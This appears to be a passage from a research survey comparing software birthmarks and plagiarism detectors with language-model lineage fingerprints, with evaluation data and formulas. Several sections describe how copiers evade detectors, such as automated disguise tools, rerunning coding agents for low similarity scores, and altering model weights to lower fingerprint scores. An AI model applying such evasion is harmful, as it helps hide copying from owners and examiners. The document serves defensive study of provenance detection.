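Myles and Collberg tested resilience on a small Java program that works like wc, the Unix word counter. They obfuscated it with Codeshield, Smokescreen, Zelix KlassMaster, and each of the 31 transformations SandMark had at the time. They also applied several transformations in succession. The similarity was 100% every time.

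The evidence for credibility was weaker. The two factorial programs were 50% similar and the two Fibonacci programs 7%. Myles and Collberg conclude that the programs in each pair probably had independent origins, but the factorial score would be inconclusive under the rule with the 80% and 20% limits. Deleting the labels probably contributes to this. It makes the graph harder to disturb but, like choosing a small k, discards details that could tell two programs apart.

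Myles and Collberg name two weaknesses. The first is any transformation that restructures loops in certain ways, since the repeated patterns come from loops. The second is *inlining*, which replaces a call to a method with a copy of the method's code. Inlining has no effect when the call is inside a loop, but it changes the graph when the program calls the method from many places. They call their evaluation preliminary and put testing on a larger set of programs at the top of their list of future work.

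Three years later, Schuler and colleagues tested one more program, an image reader called Sixlegs with 39 classes. They obfuscated it with Zelix KlassMaster and measured the whole-program-path birthmark with SandMark's own implementation. The birthmarks of the original and obfuscated versions were 8% similar, although the same obfuscator had left the word counter at 100%. Schuler and colleagues were promoting a rival dynamic birthmark, which scored 100% on Sixlegs. They couldn't extend the comparison to larger programs because SandMark's implementation couldn't handle them.

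One possible explanation is that a short program that does one simple thing produces a small graph, which is easier to find intact inside another graph. The 34 perfect scores came from separate tools and transformations, but all were for one program, the word counter. They showed that the birthmark could survive many kinds of change to that program, but not how it would perform on other software.

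### One program and no opponent

The k-gram study has the same limitation, since all its resilience scores come from Conzilla. Bai, Sun and colleagues (2008) later reported in *Dynamic K-Gram Based Software Birthmark* that a dynamic version of the k-gram birthmark was more resilient than the static one, but they too tested only Conzilla. In the University of Auckland seminar slides *Dynamic K-gram Software Birthmark*, Gouline points out that nothing in the paper suggests the result holds for any other program. Gouline also raises the possibility that other programs gave worse results and were left out. There is no evidence of that, but with a single test program a reader can't rule it out.

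Using more programs would also have exposed problems with the tools. When Schuler and colleagues tried SandMark on twelve real applications, only eight of its 33 transformations were stable enough to handle all of them. A thief may therefore be able to apply fewer transformations to an arbitrary program than a tool offers.

The tools were also made for a different purpose, mainly to stop others from understanding a program's code. Renaming every variable helps with that, but it doesn't affect a birthmark made of opcodes, which contains no names. Codeshield's 100% on Conzilla means that every 8-gram of the original still existed somewhere in the obfuscated program. Since Codeshield did no damage to the k-gram birthmark on Conzilla, the result doesn't show how much damage the birthmark could withstand from a tool that did break up instruction sequences. None of the tools wrote a new program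 from a description of what it should do, as language models now can.

SandMark came from the same research group as the two birthmarks. Collberg, Myles and Huntwork (2003) write in *Sandmark* that judging a protection method requires a well-defined threat model, meaning an account of the tools and techniques an adversary is likely to use. For watermarks, they assume the adversary knows the method but not the hidden message or the secret key.

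The birthmark studies didn't assume an adversary who knows which birthmark is being measured, which would have been a harsher test. A k-gram birthmark has no key, so anyone who knows the method can compute the score of an altered copy before releasing it. With the whole-program-path birthmark, the examiner can keep secret the input on which the program will run. SandMark could choose a series of transformations automatically, based on how complicated the code had become and how much the changes slowed it down, but none of the published tests based that choice on the score of either birthmark.

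The closest thing to a targeted attack in these studies was Myles and Collberg's 2004 test of the rival Tamada birthmarks. They first tried the SandMark transformations one at a time on the word counter and noted which ones lowered the similarity for each birthmark. They then applied the damaging ones together. The similarity fell to 0% for the starting values of variables, 1% for the sequence of calls and 52% for the list of library classes. Even this very simple form of adaptation, which required no new tools, nearly erased two of the three birthmarks.

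In three cases, Myles and Collberg also embedded a watermark in the word counter and then destroyed it with an obfuscation, while the whole-program-path birthmark remained at 100%. This shows that an intrinsic property can outlast an embedded one. But two of the three obfuscations changed the same kind of feature that carried the watermark, such as names or extra conditions in the code, so the experiment tested the watermarks much more severely than the birthmark.

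A comparison between birthmarks also depends on which transformations are tested. Lim, Park and colleagues (2008), in *Detecting Theft of Java Applications via a Static Birthmark*, found a newer design more stable than the k-gram and Tamada birthmarks. Such a ranking can help an examiner who expects thieves to use the tested tools, but a different tool could reverse it.

In their 2005 paper, Tamada and colleagues considered an adversary who edits a program by hand to change its birthmarks. They were optimistic because such editing takes skill and time, it usually makes the program slower, and changing one birthmark leaves the others in place. The first reason is much weaker once somebody automates the work, which is De Sutter's objection to counting the effort of building a tool. The second is plausible, but they didn't measure the slowdown. The third is hard to reconcile with the results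 on Conzilla, where ordinary obfuscators brought all four birthmarks combined down to 5% and 7% without any editing by hand.

Codeshield had weakened the birthmark based on the list of library classes by adding dummy error-handling classes to the code. Tamada and colleagues excluded error-handling classes from the birthmark and recovered most of the lost similarity. This repair works against an obfuscator that stays the same, but an informed adversary could study the revised birthmark and respond to it. Tamada and colleagues acknowledge that a deeper security analysis would need a reasonable model of attackers' behaviour, which is hard to quantify.

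## The contest between clone detectors and tools built to defeat them

After 2005, researchers developed birthmarks that general-purpose obfuscators barely affected. Tools built to defeat particular detectors followed, and by 2026 a language model could rewrite a whole program in about an hour.

### Four types of clone

Researchers who study duplicated code sort clones by how far the copy differs from the original. Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues (2026), in *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting*, give the usual four types, illustrated here with a function that adds up a list of prices:

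- **Type 1** is an exact copy.
- **Type 2** is a copy with new names, so that `total` becomes `s`.
- **Type 3** is a copy with some statements added, removed or changed, such as an extra line that prints the result.
- **Type 4** is code that does the same job with a different structure, such as a recursive function in place of a loop.

Types 1 to 3 are defined by edits to a text, but Type 4 is defined only by a result, so it also covers code that nobody copied, such as the two factorial programs. A detector that matched every Type 4 clone would therefore flag independently written code as copied. An examiner would like a detector that matches a Type 4 clone only when the clone descends from the original.

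### From text to behaviour

An obfuscator can rearrange a program's instructions fairly freely, but the program still needs the same services from its environment. Java programs get ready-made objects such as lists and stacks from a standard library. Schuler and colleagues built their 2007 birthmark from the calls that these objects receive while the program runs. If a stack receives the calls *pop*, *empty*, *peek* and *peek*, its sequences of length 2 are (pop, empty), (empty, peek) and (peek, peek). The birthmark is the set of all such sequences for every library object in the run. To compare two programs, Schuler and colleagues used sequences of length 5 and divided the number of shared sequences by the number of distinct sequences across both programs.

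Schuler and colleagues tested twelve real applications with more than 3,000 classes altogether. Six read PNG images and six parsed XML, a text format for structured data. Comparing programs that do the same job is a hard test of credibility. Of the 30 pairs of different programs, 28 scored 0.2 or less and so counted as independent. The other two were inconclusive. The XML pair scored higher because all six parsers call one library object whose methods only work in a certain order. When the researchers ignored that object, the pair's score fell into the independent range.

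To test resilience, they made ten obfuscated versions of each program with SandMark and Zelix KlassMaster. All 120 versions still counted as copies, and for ten of the twelve programs every score was perfect. The other two programs ran several tasks at once, which changed the order of some calls from run to run. No earlier birthmark had done nearly as well on real applications. But obfuscators rename things, split classes and merge methods, none of which affects library calls, so the result is mainly evidence that these two products leave library calls alone.

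Schuler and colleagues considered an adversary who knows the birthmark and makes the program issue extra library calls. The copy would stop counting as a copy once more than a fifth of all the sequences were new. To score 0.2 and pass as independent, it would need four new sequences for every original one. They expected the extra calls to use more memory and slow the program, and cleverer changes to need manual work, but they didn't measure any of this.

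Wang and colleagues moved from Java's library to the operating system in 2009. Their birthmark is a graph of *system calls*, the requests a program makes to the operating system, such as opening a file. An arrow joins two calls when one depends on the other, so adding unrelated calls should leave the original arrows in place. In *Software Plagiarism Detection with Birthmarks based on Dynamic Key Instruction Sequences*, Tian, Zheng and colleagues object that comparing such graphs becomes impractical at a few thousand nodes. System calls are also of little use for examining programs that make few of them, such as scientific software, and they differ between Windows and Linux. Tian and colleagues tested a simpler birthmark by Wang's group, based on short sequences of system calls, and it gave more wrong verdicts and more inconclusive ones than their own.

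Tian and colleagues' birthmark, DYKIS, uses the processor's instructions. The examiner runs the program and keeps only the instructions that both compute a new value and depend on the input. This discards the many instructions that only move data, which vary with the compiler. The birthmark counts how often each sequence of four consecutive opcodes appears in what remains. When the researchers compiled the compression program gzip in different ways, the versions' average similarity was 0.40 across all instructions and 0.90 across those kept.

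The full sample contained 342 versions of 28 programs. A score of at least 0.75 meant a copy, and 0.25 or less meant independence.

| Comparison | Pairs | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Original and version with one SandMark transformation | 156 | 155 copies, 1 inconclusive |
| Original and version with several transformations | 47 | 45 copies, 2 inconclusive |
| Independent programs for different kinds of job | 74 | 74 independent |
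| Independent programs for the same kind of job | 31 | 21 independent, 7 inconclusive, 3 copies |

Tian and colleagues report an average of 90.5% correct for the last two rows, but every error came from programs with similar jobs, where about a third of the verdicts were wrong or inconclusive. Some of these errors are worse than others. Of the three pairs that counted as copies, two did share library code. The third was a pair of separately written programs for MD5, a published algorithm that turns a file into a short hash. Both carried out the same prescribed steps, so a birthmark built from those steps could hardly tell them apart.

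Tian and colleagues argue that an informed adversary couldn't add or reorder key instructions without breaking the program. They support this with general-purpose obfuscators that do some adding and reordering, not with a tool aimed at DYKIS. They acknowledge that a copier could hide key instructions by exploiting gaps in how DYKIS traces the input. DYKIS also compares whole runs, so it misses a thief who copies only a small part of a program.

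Semantic comparison of binary code comes closer to detecting Type 4 clones. Tian and colleagues describe a method by Luo and colleagues that turns each short block of instructions into a formula for what the block computes, then uses a theorem prover to check which formulas are equivalent. It would match a block that computes x + x with one that computes 2x, even though they share no arithmetic instruction. The score depends on the longest sequence of equivalent blocks in the two programs. Tian and colleagues consider the method too slow for large programs and say it has trouble with jumps whose destination is computed only at run time. Even a fast version would detect only rewrites that keep the same intermediate steps, since a different algorithm produces formulas that aren't equivalent.

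### Tools aimed at a known detector

Programming courses provide the clearest examples of software written to beat a particular detector. Many universities check assignments with Moss or JPlag, which both work on source code. JPlag turns each program into a series of tokens that record the kind of each statement but not the names in it. It then looks for runs of tokens that two programs share and reports how much of the programs those runs cover. Moss compares a selection of k-grams instead. Renaming and reformatting therefore have no effect on either tool.

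JPlag ignores short runs of matching tokens, because any two programs share some by chance and counting them would produce too many false matches. For Python, a run must be at least 12 tokens long by default. *Same Same But Different* (2025) identifies this minimum as the weak point. Two programs can share most of their tokens and still score close to zero if the shared runs are all short. According to the paper, two routine restructuring steps can be enough to evade common detectors.

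For a long time this seemed to matter little. Sağlam and Schmid (2025) explain in *Evaluating Software Plagiarism Detection in the Age of AI* that a plagiarism detector works only as long as defeating it takes more effort than doing the assignment. Disguising a program by hand is tedious, and a student who understands the program well enough to do it has little need to copy.

Devore-McDonald and Berger removed this protection with *Mossad* (2020), a program that disguises copied assignments automatically. The disguised copies got scores on Moss and JPlag that were indistinguishable from those of unrelated assignments. Graduate teaching assistants rated the disguised code as readable as real students' code, so a manual check might not have caught them either. Mossad works towards a chosen similarity threshold, so it is a fully informed adversary, unlike any of the obfuscators in the birthmark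 studies. Devore-McDonald and Berger also describe a partial countermeasure for compiled languages such as C and C++.

Sağlam and Schmid evaluated two newer defences for JPlag. *Token sequence normalization* works out which statements depend on which others, removes those that have no effect and puts the rest into a standard order. *Subsequence match merging* joins neighbouring matches separated by small gaps, whatever caused the gaps. The evaluation used real solutions from six university assignments and involved more than four million comparisons.

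JPlag alone did very badly against automatic insertion of useless statements. The median similarity between a disguised copy and its source was between 5% and 20%, and for one assignment it was lower than the median for unrelated solutions. With both defences, the median rose to between 97% and 100% for the four Java assignments and to about 74% for the two C++ assignments. Mossad disguised the C++ programs and a different tool disguised the Java ones, so the weaker C++ result may be due to the tool or to the language.

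The defences helped much less against other kinds of disguise. The gap between the median scores of copies and unrelated programs grew by up to 22 percentage points when a tool had restructured the code, and by up to 19 points when GPT-4, a 2023 language model, had rewritten it. Normalization hardly helped in either case, because it targets inserted and reordered statements. The defences also raised the median scores of unrelated programs, but by less than 7 points.

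Sağlam and Schmid also let the adversary respond. They ran a generator that works towards a target score against the improved JPlag. It needed much more computation to reach the target, and the resulting programs were suspiciously long. This is a real gain for the defender, but the generator's method stayed the same. A new generator could use a kind of change that the defences handle less well.

### Rewriting by language models

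Language models can disguise code without special programming. In *Detection of LLM-assisted Code Plagiarism Using k-gram Software Birthmarks*, Fedorov, Monden and colleagues (2026) asked three models to rewrite 352 Java files. They told the models to keep the functionality but change the syntax, format and structure so that the result would differ from the original. They did not tell the models which detector would examine the code.

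Fedorov and colleagues measured success by the harmonic mean of two rates, which is low if either rate is low. The rates were the share of rewritten files that the birthmark recognized and the share of unrelated pairs that it kept apart. The best similarity measure, the Dice index, averaged 0.946. It doubles the number of shared k-grams and divides by the sum of the two files' totals. Edit distance, which depends on the order of the k-grams, scored only 0.276 because the models had moved much of the code around. Longer sequences survived rewriting less often, and the best values of k were 2 and 3, shorter than the 4 or 5 that Myles and Collberg had recommended in 2005.

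A birthmark from 2005 thus held up well against models from 2026, but the conditions were favourable. The unrelated files came from different projects, which mostly do different things. The 0.946 is a best case, because Fedorov and colleagues chose the threshold on the same files they used to measure performance. They excluded 103 rewritten files that didn't compile, and they report no check that the rest still worked as before. The smallest of the three models by name, ChatGPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, produced the fewest broken files, and its rewrites were the hardest to detect, with an average score of 0.86 against 0.93 for each of the others. A more capable rewriter may well lower the score further.

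Judging a whole project requires combining the scores of its files, and a plain average can hide copying when a thief has reused only a few of them. Suppose a project has ten files of equal size, and a suspect project contains exact copies of two. If those two score 1.0 and the best matches for the other eight score 0.2, the average is 0.36, the same as for an unrelated project whose files all score 0.36. Fedorov and colleagues therefore average only the highest-scoring fraction of matches. With the top fifth, the project with copied files scores 1.0 and the unrelated one still scores 0.36. They also give larger files more weight, since small, generic files often resemble each other by chance. On different versions of 35 Java projects, this method did better than earlier ways of combining scores, but the test involved neither an adversary nor a language model.

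Moumoula and colleagues combined the two problems by having coding agents rewrite six whole Python projects. *Coding agents* are language models that can edit files, run programs and correct their own mistakes. The projects had copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a derived work to do so on the same terms. Each agent could read the original code and kept working until its version passed a fixed set of tests. Nobody edited the code by hand, and the agents were not prompted to evade a licence or hide the copying.

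When asked for a new architecture from the ground up, three agents produced 54 rewrites with a median JPlag similarity of 12.6% to the originals. Rewrites of different projects scored up to 10.5% against each other. Of the 54 rewrites, 22 scored no higher than that against their own source, so JPlag could not distinguish those 22 from unrelated code, as expected of a tool designed for Types 1 to 3. In a smaller test on one project, a prompt that kept the file layout gave a median similarity of 64%.

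The scores were also erratic. One agent rewrote the same project three times from the same prompt, and the results scored 48.2%, 2.2% and 38.7%. Differences between repeated runs accounted for 61% of the variance in the scores, and the choice of agent accounted for 0.1%. A copier could run the agent several times and publish the version with the lowest score. For every combination of agent and project, the lowest of the three scores was 17.2% or less.

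People already offer such scores as evidence. In March 2026 the maintainer of chardet, a Python library that detects a text file's character encoding, used a coding agent to rewrite it and released the new version under a more permissive licence. The original author objected. The maintainer replied that JPlag had found at most 1.29% similarity to the previous version. Moumoula and colleagues take no side, but in their experiment agents that had access to the original code produced scores almost as low, so we can't tell from the figure whether the new code is independent.

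They then looked for traces that might outlast a rewrite, such as the external libraries a program uses and its distinctive names and constants. The rewrites kept 54% of the original's external libraries, while unrelated projects had only 10% of them. But one of the researchers had also written an independent program for each of the six tasks, and those programs used 54% of the original's libraries too, because anyone who writes, say, a face-swapping program needs much the same libraries. The names and constants were no better at separating rewrites from independent programs. These results show that a trace can look reliable when rewrites are compared only with unrelated code. They don't prove that no useful trace exists, since there were only six independent programs, all by one person who extended them after seeing the first results.

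### What cheap rewriting does to the adversary's cost

Writing an independent replacement used to require the same work that a thief was trying to avoid by stealing. An agent's rewrite is derived from the original, which the agent reads, but it can score as low as an independent program would. In the 54 ground-up rewrites, of programs with between about 900 and 10,000 lines of code, the agent's first session took a median of 30 minutes and the repairs took another 20.

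Birthmarks, like plagiarism detectors, relied on evasion requiring skilled labour. Language models reduce the labour needed even without information about the detector, and an adversary who can run the detector can have the model try again until the score is low enough.

Rewriting can still break a program. Eight of the 54 rewrites failed their tests, six of them on a project that generates speech. The tests ran only 20% to 58% of the lines in the original programs, so a rewrite that passed could still have lost functions the tests didn't cover. A thief who needs a dependable product has to find and repair such losses. Automation can also help the examiner. De Sutter points out that obfuscators used to destroy a program's names permanently, but machine learning can now reconstruct meaningful ones.

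### No agreed measure of strength

It is hard to say how far either side has come, because researchers don't agree on how to measure strength. De Sutter reviews four criteria for obfuscation used since the late 1990s: potency (how much harder the code becomes for a person to understand), resilience to automatic tools, stealth (how well the altered code blends in) and cost. Researchers have defined these criteria in incompatible ways, and nobody has found a generally accepted way to measure them.

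Potency is hard to measure. The original proposal was to divide the code's complexity after obfuscation by its complexity before. But adding code that obviously does nothing raises the complexity without confusing anyone. The result also depends on whether one measures the source code, the compiled program or what a tool reconstructs from it. A general score also doesn't reflect what a particular adversary wants. Someone looking for a secret key inside a program may not need to understand the rest. De Sutter proposes eight new criteria, including how sensitive a method is to the program it is applied to. The whole-program-path birthmark would have done badly on this criterion, because it scored 100% on a word counter and 8% on an image reader.

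Research on detectors has the same problem. The table compares the measures in the studies above.

| Study | What counts as a copy | What the adversary knew in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Schuler and colleagues | Score of at least 0.80 | Nothing about the birthmark |
| Tian and colleagues | Score of at least 0.75 | Nothing about the birthmark |
| Sağlam and Schmid | No threshold; they compare medians | Some tools targeted such detectors, and one kind worked towards a score |
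| Fedorov and colleagues, on rewritten files | Best threshold for the same data | That the code should look different |
| Moumoula and colleagues | No threshold; below 25% counts as low | Nothing about the detector |

The scores come from different formulas applied to different programs, so a score of 0.80 in one study can't be compared with 0.80 in another. Sağlam and Schmid reject thresholds altogether, because typical scores differ from one assignment to the next and a researcher who picks a threshold after seeing the results can make a favoured method look good. Their alternative, the gap between the medians, is fairer for comparing methods but, like the AUROC, can't be used to decide whether a single suspicious program is a copy.

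### Which lessons apply to models

The biggest difference between models and programs is how much a copier can change without affecting the output. A copier can rewrite a program in endless ways that preserve its output, and run a set of tests as a quick, partial check that nothing has broken. Far fewer such edits are known for models, though reordering the hidden units is one. Most other common changes, such as fine-tuning, pruning or quantization, alter a model's behaviour at least slightly.

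This gives the examiner of a model an advantage that the owner of a program doesn't have. An adversary who keeps altering the weights to lower a similarity score may also make the model worse, and has to measure the damage across everything the model is supposed to do. But the examiner also has a disadvantage, because a fine-tuned model needn't give the same answers as the original, whereas a copied program that still does its job should.

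Although programs have become much easier to rewrite, this doesn't carry over directly to models either. A coding agent can read a program and write a different one that does the same job, but it can't write a new model just by reading a file of weights. The nearest equivalent is to train another model on the first one's outputs, which requires data and computing power.

DYKIS made no mistakes on pairs of programs that did different jobs, but it had trouble with a third of the pairs that did similar jobs. A model fingerprint could also seem error-free if its designers compared only models of different sizes and architectures. The hard controls are independent models with the same architecture and similar training data. Tests also need repeating, because fine-tuning usually involves chance, for example in the order of the training examples. A high score for one altered model is weak evidence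 that the next will score high, just as the result for one rewrite of a program was a poor guide to the result for the next.

Mossad's success suggests that any fingerprint whose score an adversary can compute should also be tested by letting the adversary work towards a chosen score. For the integrity question, though, the adversary would aim for a high score. None of the tools in these studies tried to produce a false match, so we can infer little from them about how difficult that would be.

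## Experiments on model fingerprints under ordinary modification

Researchers can test lineage fingerprints on a large supply of altered language models with known origins, an advantage Myles and Collberg lacked. Developers constantly fine-tune, merge, quantize and prune published models, then publish the results and usually name the parent. Hardly any of them are trying to hide anything, so the altered models are more like programs run through a general-purpose obfuscator than the output of a tool like Mossad.

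### Weights

The simplest method is to write out the corresponding weights of two models as two long lists, a and b, and compute their cosine similarity. *AttnDiff* (2026) gives the formula for this score, known as PCS (parameter cosine similarity):

PCS = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Independently trained models score near 0, because two unrelated lists of billions of parameters are almost at right angles. Zeng, Wang and colleagues observed in *HuRef* (2023) that the direction of a model's list hardly changes once pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text, has converged. A fine-tuned model's list therefore still points almost the same way as its parent's.

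Reordering a model's internal numbers ruins this score, as it did for the small network above. Zeng and colleagues therefore built a second score, ICS (invariant cosine similarity), from products of weight matrices in which any reordering cancels out. One such product comes from *attention*, the part of each layer that lets the model draw on earlier words in the text:

M = E Q Kᵀ Eᵀ

Each row of E holds the numbers the model stores for one *token*, a word or piece of a word. Q and K are the query and key matrices, two of the layer's four attention matrices. The result, M, is a table with one entry for each pair of tokens. To compare two models, the examiner flattens each model's tables into one list and takes the cosine similarity of the two lists.

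Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Transformer*, use singular values instead. Their method, GhostSpec, starts from two products in each layer, Q Kᵀ and V O, where V and O are the other two attention matrices (value and output). The examiner then

1. computes the singular values of each product,
2. keeps the largest ones and rescales them to run from 0 to 1,
3. averages the squared differences between the two models' values, layer by layer, and
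4. converts this average distance into a score between 0 and 1.

GhostSpec uses only the largest singular values because fine-tuning mostly changes the small ones. If one model has more layers than the other, an alignment procedure finds the best pairing of layers and adds a penalty for skipped ones. In a preliminary check on the separate attention matrices, the average distance from Meta's Llama-2-7b was 0.0002 for four of its fine-tunes and 0.0183 for four unrelated models.

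### Activations

Two models' activations are also hard to compare directly, because their order is arbitrary and their number may differ between models. *REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) instead compares which inputs produce similar activations within each model. It runs both models on the same 200 inputs and records the activations at one layer. For each model, it builds a 200-by-200 table containing the dot product of the activations for every pair of inputs (the sum of the products of matching values). It then centers each table by subtracting row and column averages so that every row and column sums to 0.

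*Centered kernel alignment*, or CKA, is the cosine similarity between the two centered tables, S and T:

CKA = (S · T) / (‖S‖ ‖T‖)

The similarity score runs from 0 to 1 and compares two tables, one for each model, that record how similar the model's activations are for each pair of sentences. If both models produce similar activations for two sentences about cats and very different ones for a sentence about tax law, the tables will have the same pattern even if the two models' activations have nothing in common. In their main test, with Llama-2-7b as the parent, Zhang and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.96 for derived models and 0.24 for unrelated ones.

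Two later methods also apply CKA, but to different measurements. CREF uses activations along directions that represent chosen concepts, and AttnDiff uses the change in attention between two prompts with conflicting meanings.

### Gradients

A gradient describes how much a small change to each weight would change some chosen quantity. Wu, Zhao and Wang (2025), in *Gradient-Based Model Fingerprinting for LLM Similarity Detection and Family Classification*, feed random noise x into a weight matrix W, which gives the output o = xWᵀ. They then compute the gradient of the output's length with respect to W:

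G = xᵀ · o / ‖o‖

Their tool, TensorGuard, summarizes these gradients with statistics such as the mean, standard deviation and norm. These statistics, along with the model's total number of weights and its number of layers, form a fingerprint of 16 numbers. The examiner assigns an unknown model to the group with the nearest fingerprint. TensorGuard correctly classified 47 of 50 fine-tuned models (94%) from five families.

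The formula suggests that much of this fingerprint describes the architecture rather than the weights. Ten of its 16 numbers are norms, standard deviations or simple counts. Because o/‖o‖ always has length 1, the norm of G equals the length of the noise x whatever the weights are, and that length depends mainly on the layer's width. The standard deviations also contain almost no information about the weights, because they follow from the norm and the matrix's size when the mean is close to 0.

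A fingerprint like this can separate model families with different designs, but it would have trouble with independently trained models that share a design. Wu and colleagues didn't test that case, since their eight base models all differ in size. One of the three errors involved a Gemma model from which somebody had removed the part that processes images. Wu and colleagues attribute the errors to extensive fine-tuning, but removing that part also changes the number of weights, which is one of the 16 features.

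### Change from layer to layer

TrFP, which Tang and colleagues published in October 2026, also uses activations but measures how they change on the way through the network. Let h(0) be the list of numbers that enters the first layer and h(l) the activations after l layers. For each input and each layer, TrFP records three numbers:

- ρ(l) = ‖h(l+1) − h(l)‖ / ‖h(l)‖, the size of the layer's change relative to what it received;
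- δ(l) = ρ(l) − ρ(l−1), the difference from the previous layer's relative change;
- e(l) = ‖h(l+1) − h(0)‖, the distance from the starting point.

Suppose an input starts at (4, 0), moves to (4, 3) after one layer and to (0, 3) after two. The first layer's change has length 3 and its input has length 4, so ρ = 0.75, δ = 0 by definition and e = 3. The second layer's change has length 4 and its input has length 5, so ρ = 0.8, δ = 0.05 and e = 5. All three numbers are computed from lengths, so reordering the coordinates does not change them.

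The examiner then subtracts each layer's average over all the inputs and divides by the typical spread. The adjusted numbers show which inputs cause unusually large or small changes at each depth. The final score is the average cosine similarity between the two models' adjusted numbers, with layers matched by relative depth.

### Six methods at one threshold

Tang and colleagues compared TrFP with five earlier methods on seven model families. They collected eight versions of each, including fine-tuned, merged, quantized and distilled ones, or 56 models in all. They treated each family's base and instruction-tuned versions as possible parents and compared each of these 14 models with all the others, which gave 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs. PCS doesn't work on the quantized models, so they tested it on only 84 related and 588 unrelated pairs. A score of 0.5 or more counted as a match.

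| Method | True positive rate | True negative rate | Average score, unrelated pairs | Average score, related pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrFP | 100% | 100% | 0.248 | 0.887 |
| ICS | 93.9% | 100% | 0.003 | 0.933 |
| PCS | 91.7% | 100% | 0.034 | 0.906 |
| AttnDiff | 100% | 28.6% | 0.751 | 0.988 |
| CREF | 100% | 2.1% | 0.692 | 0.898 |
| REEF | 100% | 0% | 0.728 | 0.889 |

The *true negative rate* is the share of unrelated pairs that a method correctly identifies as unrelated. The two weight-based scores, PCS and ICS, made no false matches, but PCS missed seven related pairs and ICS missed six. All three methods that use CKA found every related pair, but REEF also matched all 672 unrelated pairs.

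TrFP made no errors, but its designers ran the rival methods themselves and chose the threshold of 0.5, which they took from the REEF paper and their own earlier work on CREF. That threshold is reasonable for REEF but may not suit methods whose scores have quite different scales. ICS, for example, gives unrelated models an average score of only 0.003, so a lower threshold might have caught some of the related models it missed. The 672 unrelated pairs also come from only 21 combinations of families, so they amount to fewer than 672 independent tests.

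### Why unrelated models look alike

Part of REEF's problem is a bias in CKA. Tang and colleagues generated two unrelated sets of random numbers, each with 200 samples and 8,192 dimensions (the length of each list of activations), and the CKA between them was 0.976.

CKA gives unrelated random data a high similarity score when there are far more dimensions than samples. Very long random vectors are nearly at right angles to one another, so each sample resembles only itself. CKA compares two tables of similarities between samples, and in this case both have large entries on the diagonal and almost nothing elsewhere, so they look alike. For independent random data with n samples and d dimensions, CKA is close to d/(d + n), which is 0.976 for 200 samples and 8,192 dimensions. A corrected version of CKA, which ignores the diagonal and adjusts for the remaining bias, gave 0.001 for the same sizes.

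The correction helps much less with real models, whose activations are far from random. Tang and colleagues applied corrected CKA to seven pretrained models, none derived from another, and every pair still scored between 0.61 and 0.80, with an average of 0.69. When they kept the architectures but randomized all the weights, the average fell to 0.46. Much of the similarity therefore comes from training, probably because models trained on similar text learn similar relations between inputs. For example, any competent language model should produce more similar activations for two sentences about cats than for a sentence about cats and one about tax law.

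Repeating REEF's procedure on 14 models showed that the bias mattered little. Correcting for it lowered the average similarity from 0.718 to 0.646 for unrelated pairs and from 0.843 to 0.801 for related pairs, and the two groups still overlapped.

This seems to contradict the average of 0.24 that Zhang and colleagues found for unrelated models, but the difference may be due to the parent they chose. Wang and colleagues ran REEF with two parents. Against Llama-2-7b, two unrelated models scored 0.25 and 0.27, much as in the original paper. Against Mistral-7B, two unrelated models scored 0.75 and 0.83, while four models derived from Mistral scored between 0.85 and 0.89. REEF's main test, like the early birthmark studies, relied too much on one example, in this case a parent that happens to be easy to tell apart from other models.

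Wu and colleagues also found that REEF barely distinguished a fine-tune of Llama-3.2-3B from an unrelated Qwen model. They attribute this to the file format in which developers now distribute most models. Similarity between unrelated models is a better explanation, because a file format only stores the weights and shouldn't affect the activations they produce.

### Finding the closest family

REEF did much better in other studies. Xu and Sheng, whose own fingerprint uses refusals, ran a test on 48 altered models from six families and report 100% accuracy for both REEF and HuRef. In that test, a method only had to score the true family higher than the other five.

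Suppose a suspect model scores 0.89 against its parent and 0.73 against each of five unrelated models. Ranking the six candidates by score correctly identifies the parent, but a threshold of 0.5 also falsely matches all five unrelated models. REEF can therefore succeed in every case in one study and reject no unrelated pair in another without the results contradicting each other.

Ranking is suitable when the examiner already knows that one of the candidates is the parent. But an accused developer may say that the model has no parent, and ranking can't test this, since some candidate always comes first. An examiner who relied on ranking alone would accuse every independent developer of copying.

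Ranking also gets harder when the candidates are close relatives. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) tested REEF on 22 suspect models, with other members of the same family among the candidates. REEF put the right parent among the top three in 21 cases, which would be useful for narrowing down a search, but ranked it first in only 15. Its AUROC was between 0.95 and 0.97, depending on which pairs the calculation included.

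Giving each method its own threshold is fairer to REEF. Wang and colleagues tested several methods on 55 pairs, using the threshold that suited each method best. They measured success by F1, the harmonic mean of the true positive rate and the share of reported matches that are correct. REEF scored 0.961, PCS scored 0.901, and the two versions of GhostSpec scored 0.973 and 0.987. These scores are best cases, because they chose each threshold using the same pairs on which they measured the result. REEF's threshold is also hard to choose in advance. In their examples, any value from about 0.3 to 0.9 would work for Llama-2-7b, but the threshold for Mistral-7B would have to be between 0.83 and 0.85.

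### Fine-tuning, merging and pruning

Tang and colleagues also measured how well each score survives particular changes. The table's first three columns compare Llama-2-7b with models derived from it, and the last column compares a merged model with the three models that went into it.

| Method | Fine-tuned on 370 million tokens | Fine-tuned on 700 billion tokens | Pruned to 1.3 billion weights | Merged from three models |
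|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCS | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| ICS | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.93–0.95 |
| REEF | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.89–0.93 |
| CREF | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.95–0.97 |
| AttnDiff | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99–1.00 |
| TrFP | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.80–0.81 |

Ordinary fine-tuning hardly affects any of these fingerprints. Llemma, the model in the second column, is an extreme case because its further training amounted to about a third of Llama 2's original training. Its PCS of 0.51 is still far above the 0.03 average for unrelated models, so its weights still indicate its parent, but its ICS fell to the level of an unrelated model. GhostSpec, which also uses weights, scored 0.95 on Llemma in Wang and colleagues' tests.

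The effect of pruning depends on the kind. *Unstructured* pruning sets individual weights to zero. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, PCS stayed around 0.96 after this kind of pruning. *Structured* pruning removes whole rows, columns or layers, so the remaining weights no longer line up and PCS drops to almost zero. GhostSpec still scored 0.89 on the model pruned to 1.3 billion weights.

Zhang and colleagues report that REEF can identify a model even after pruning removes 90% of its weights. But models pruned that heavily without retraining predict text very badly, so a thief would have little use for one.

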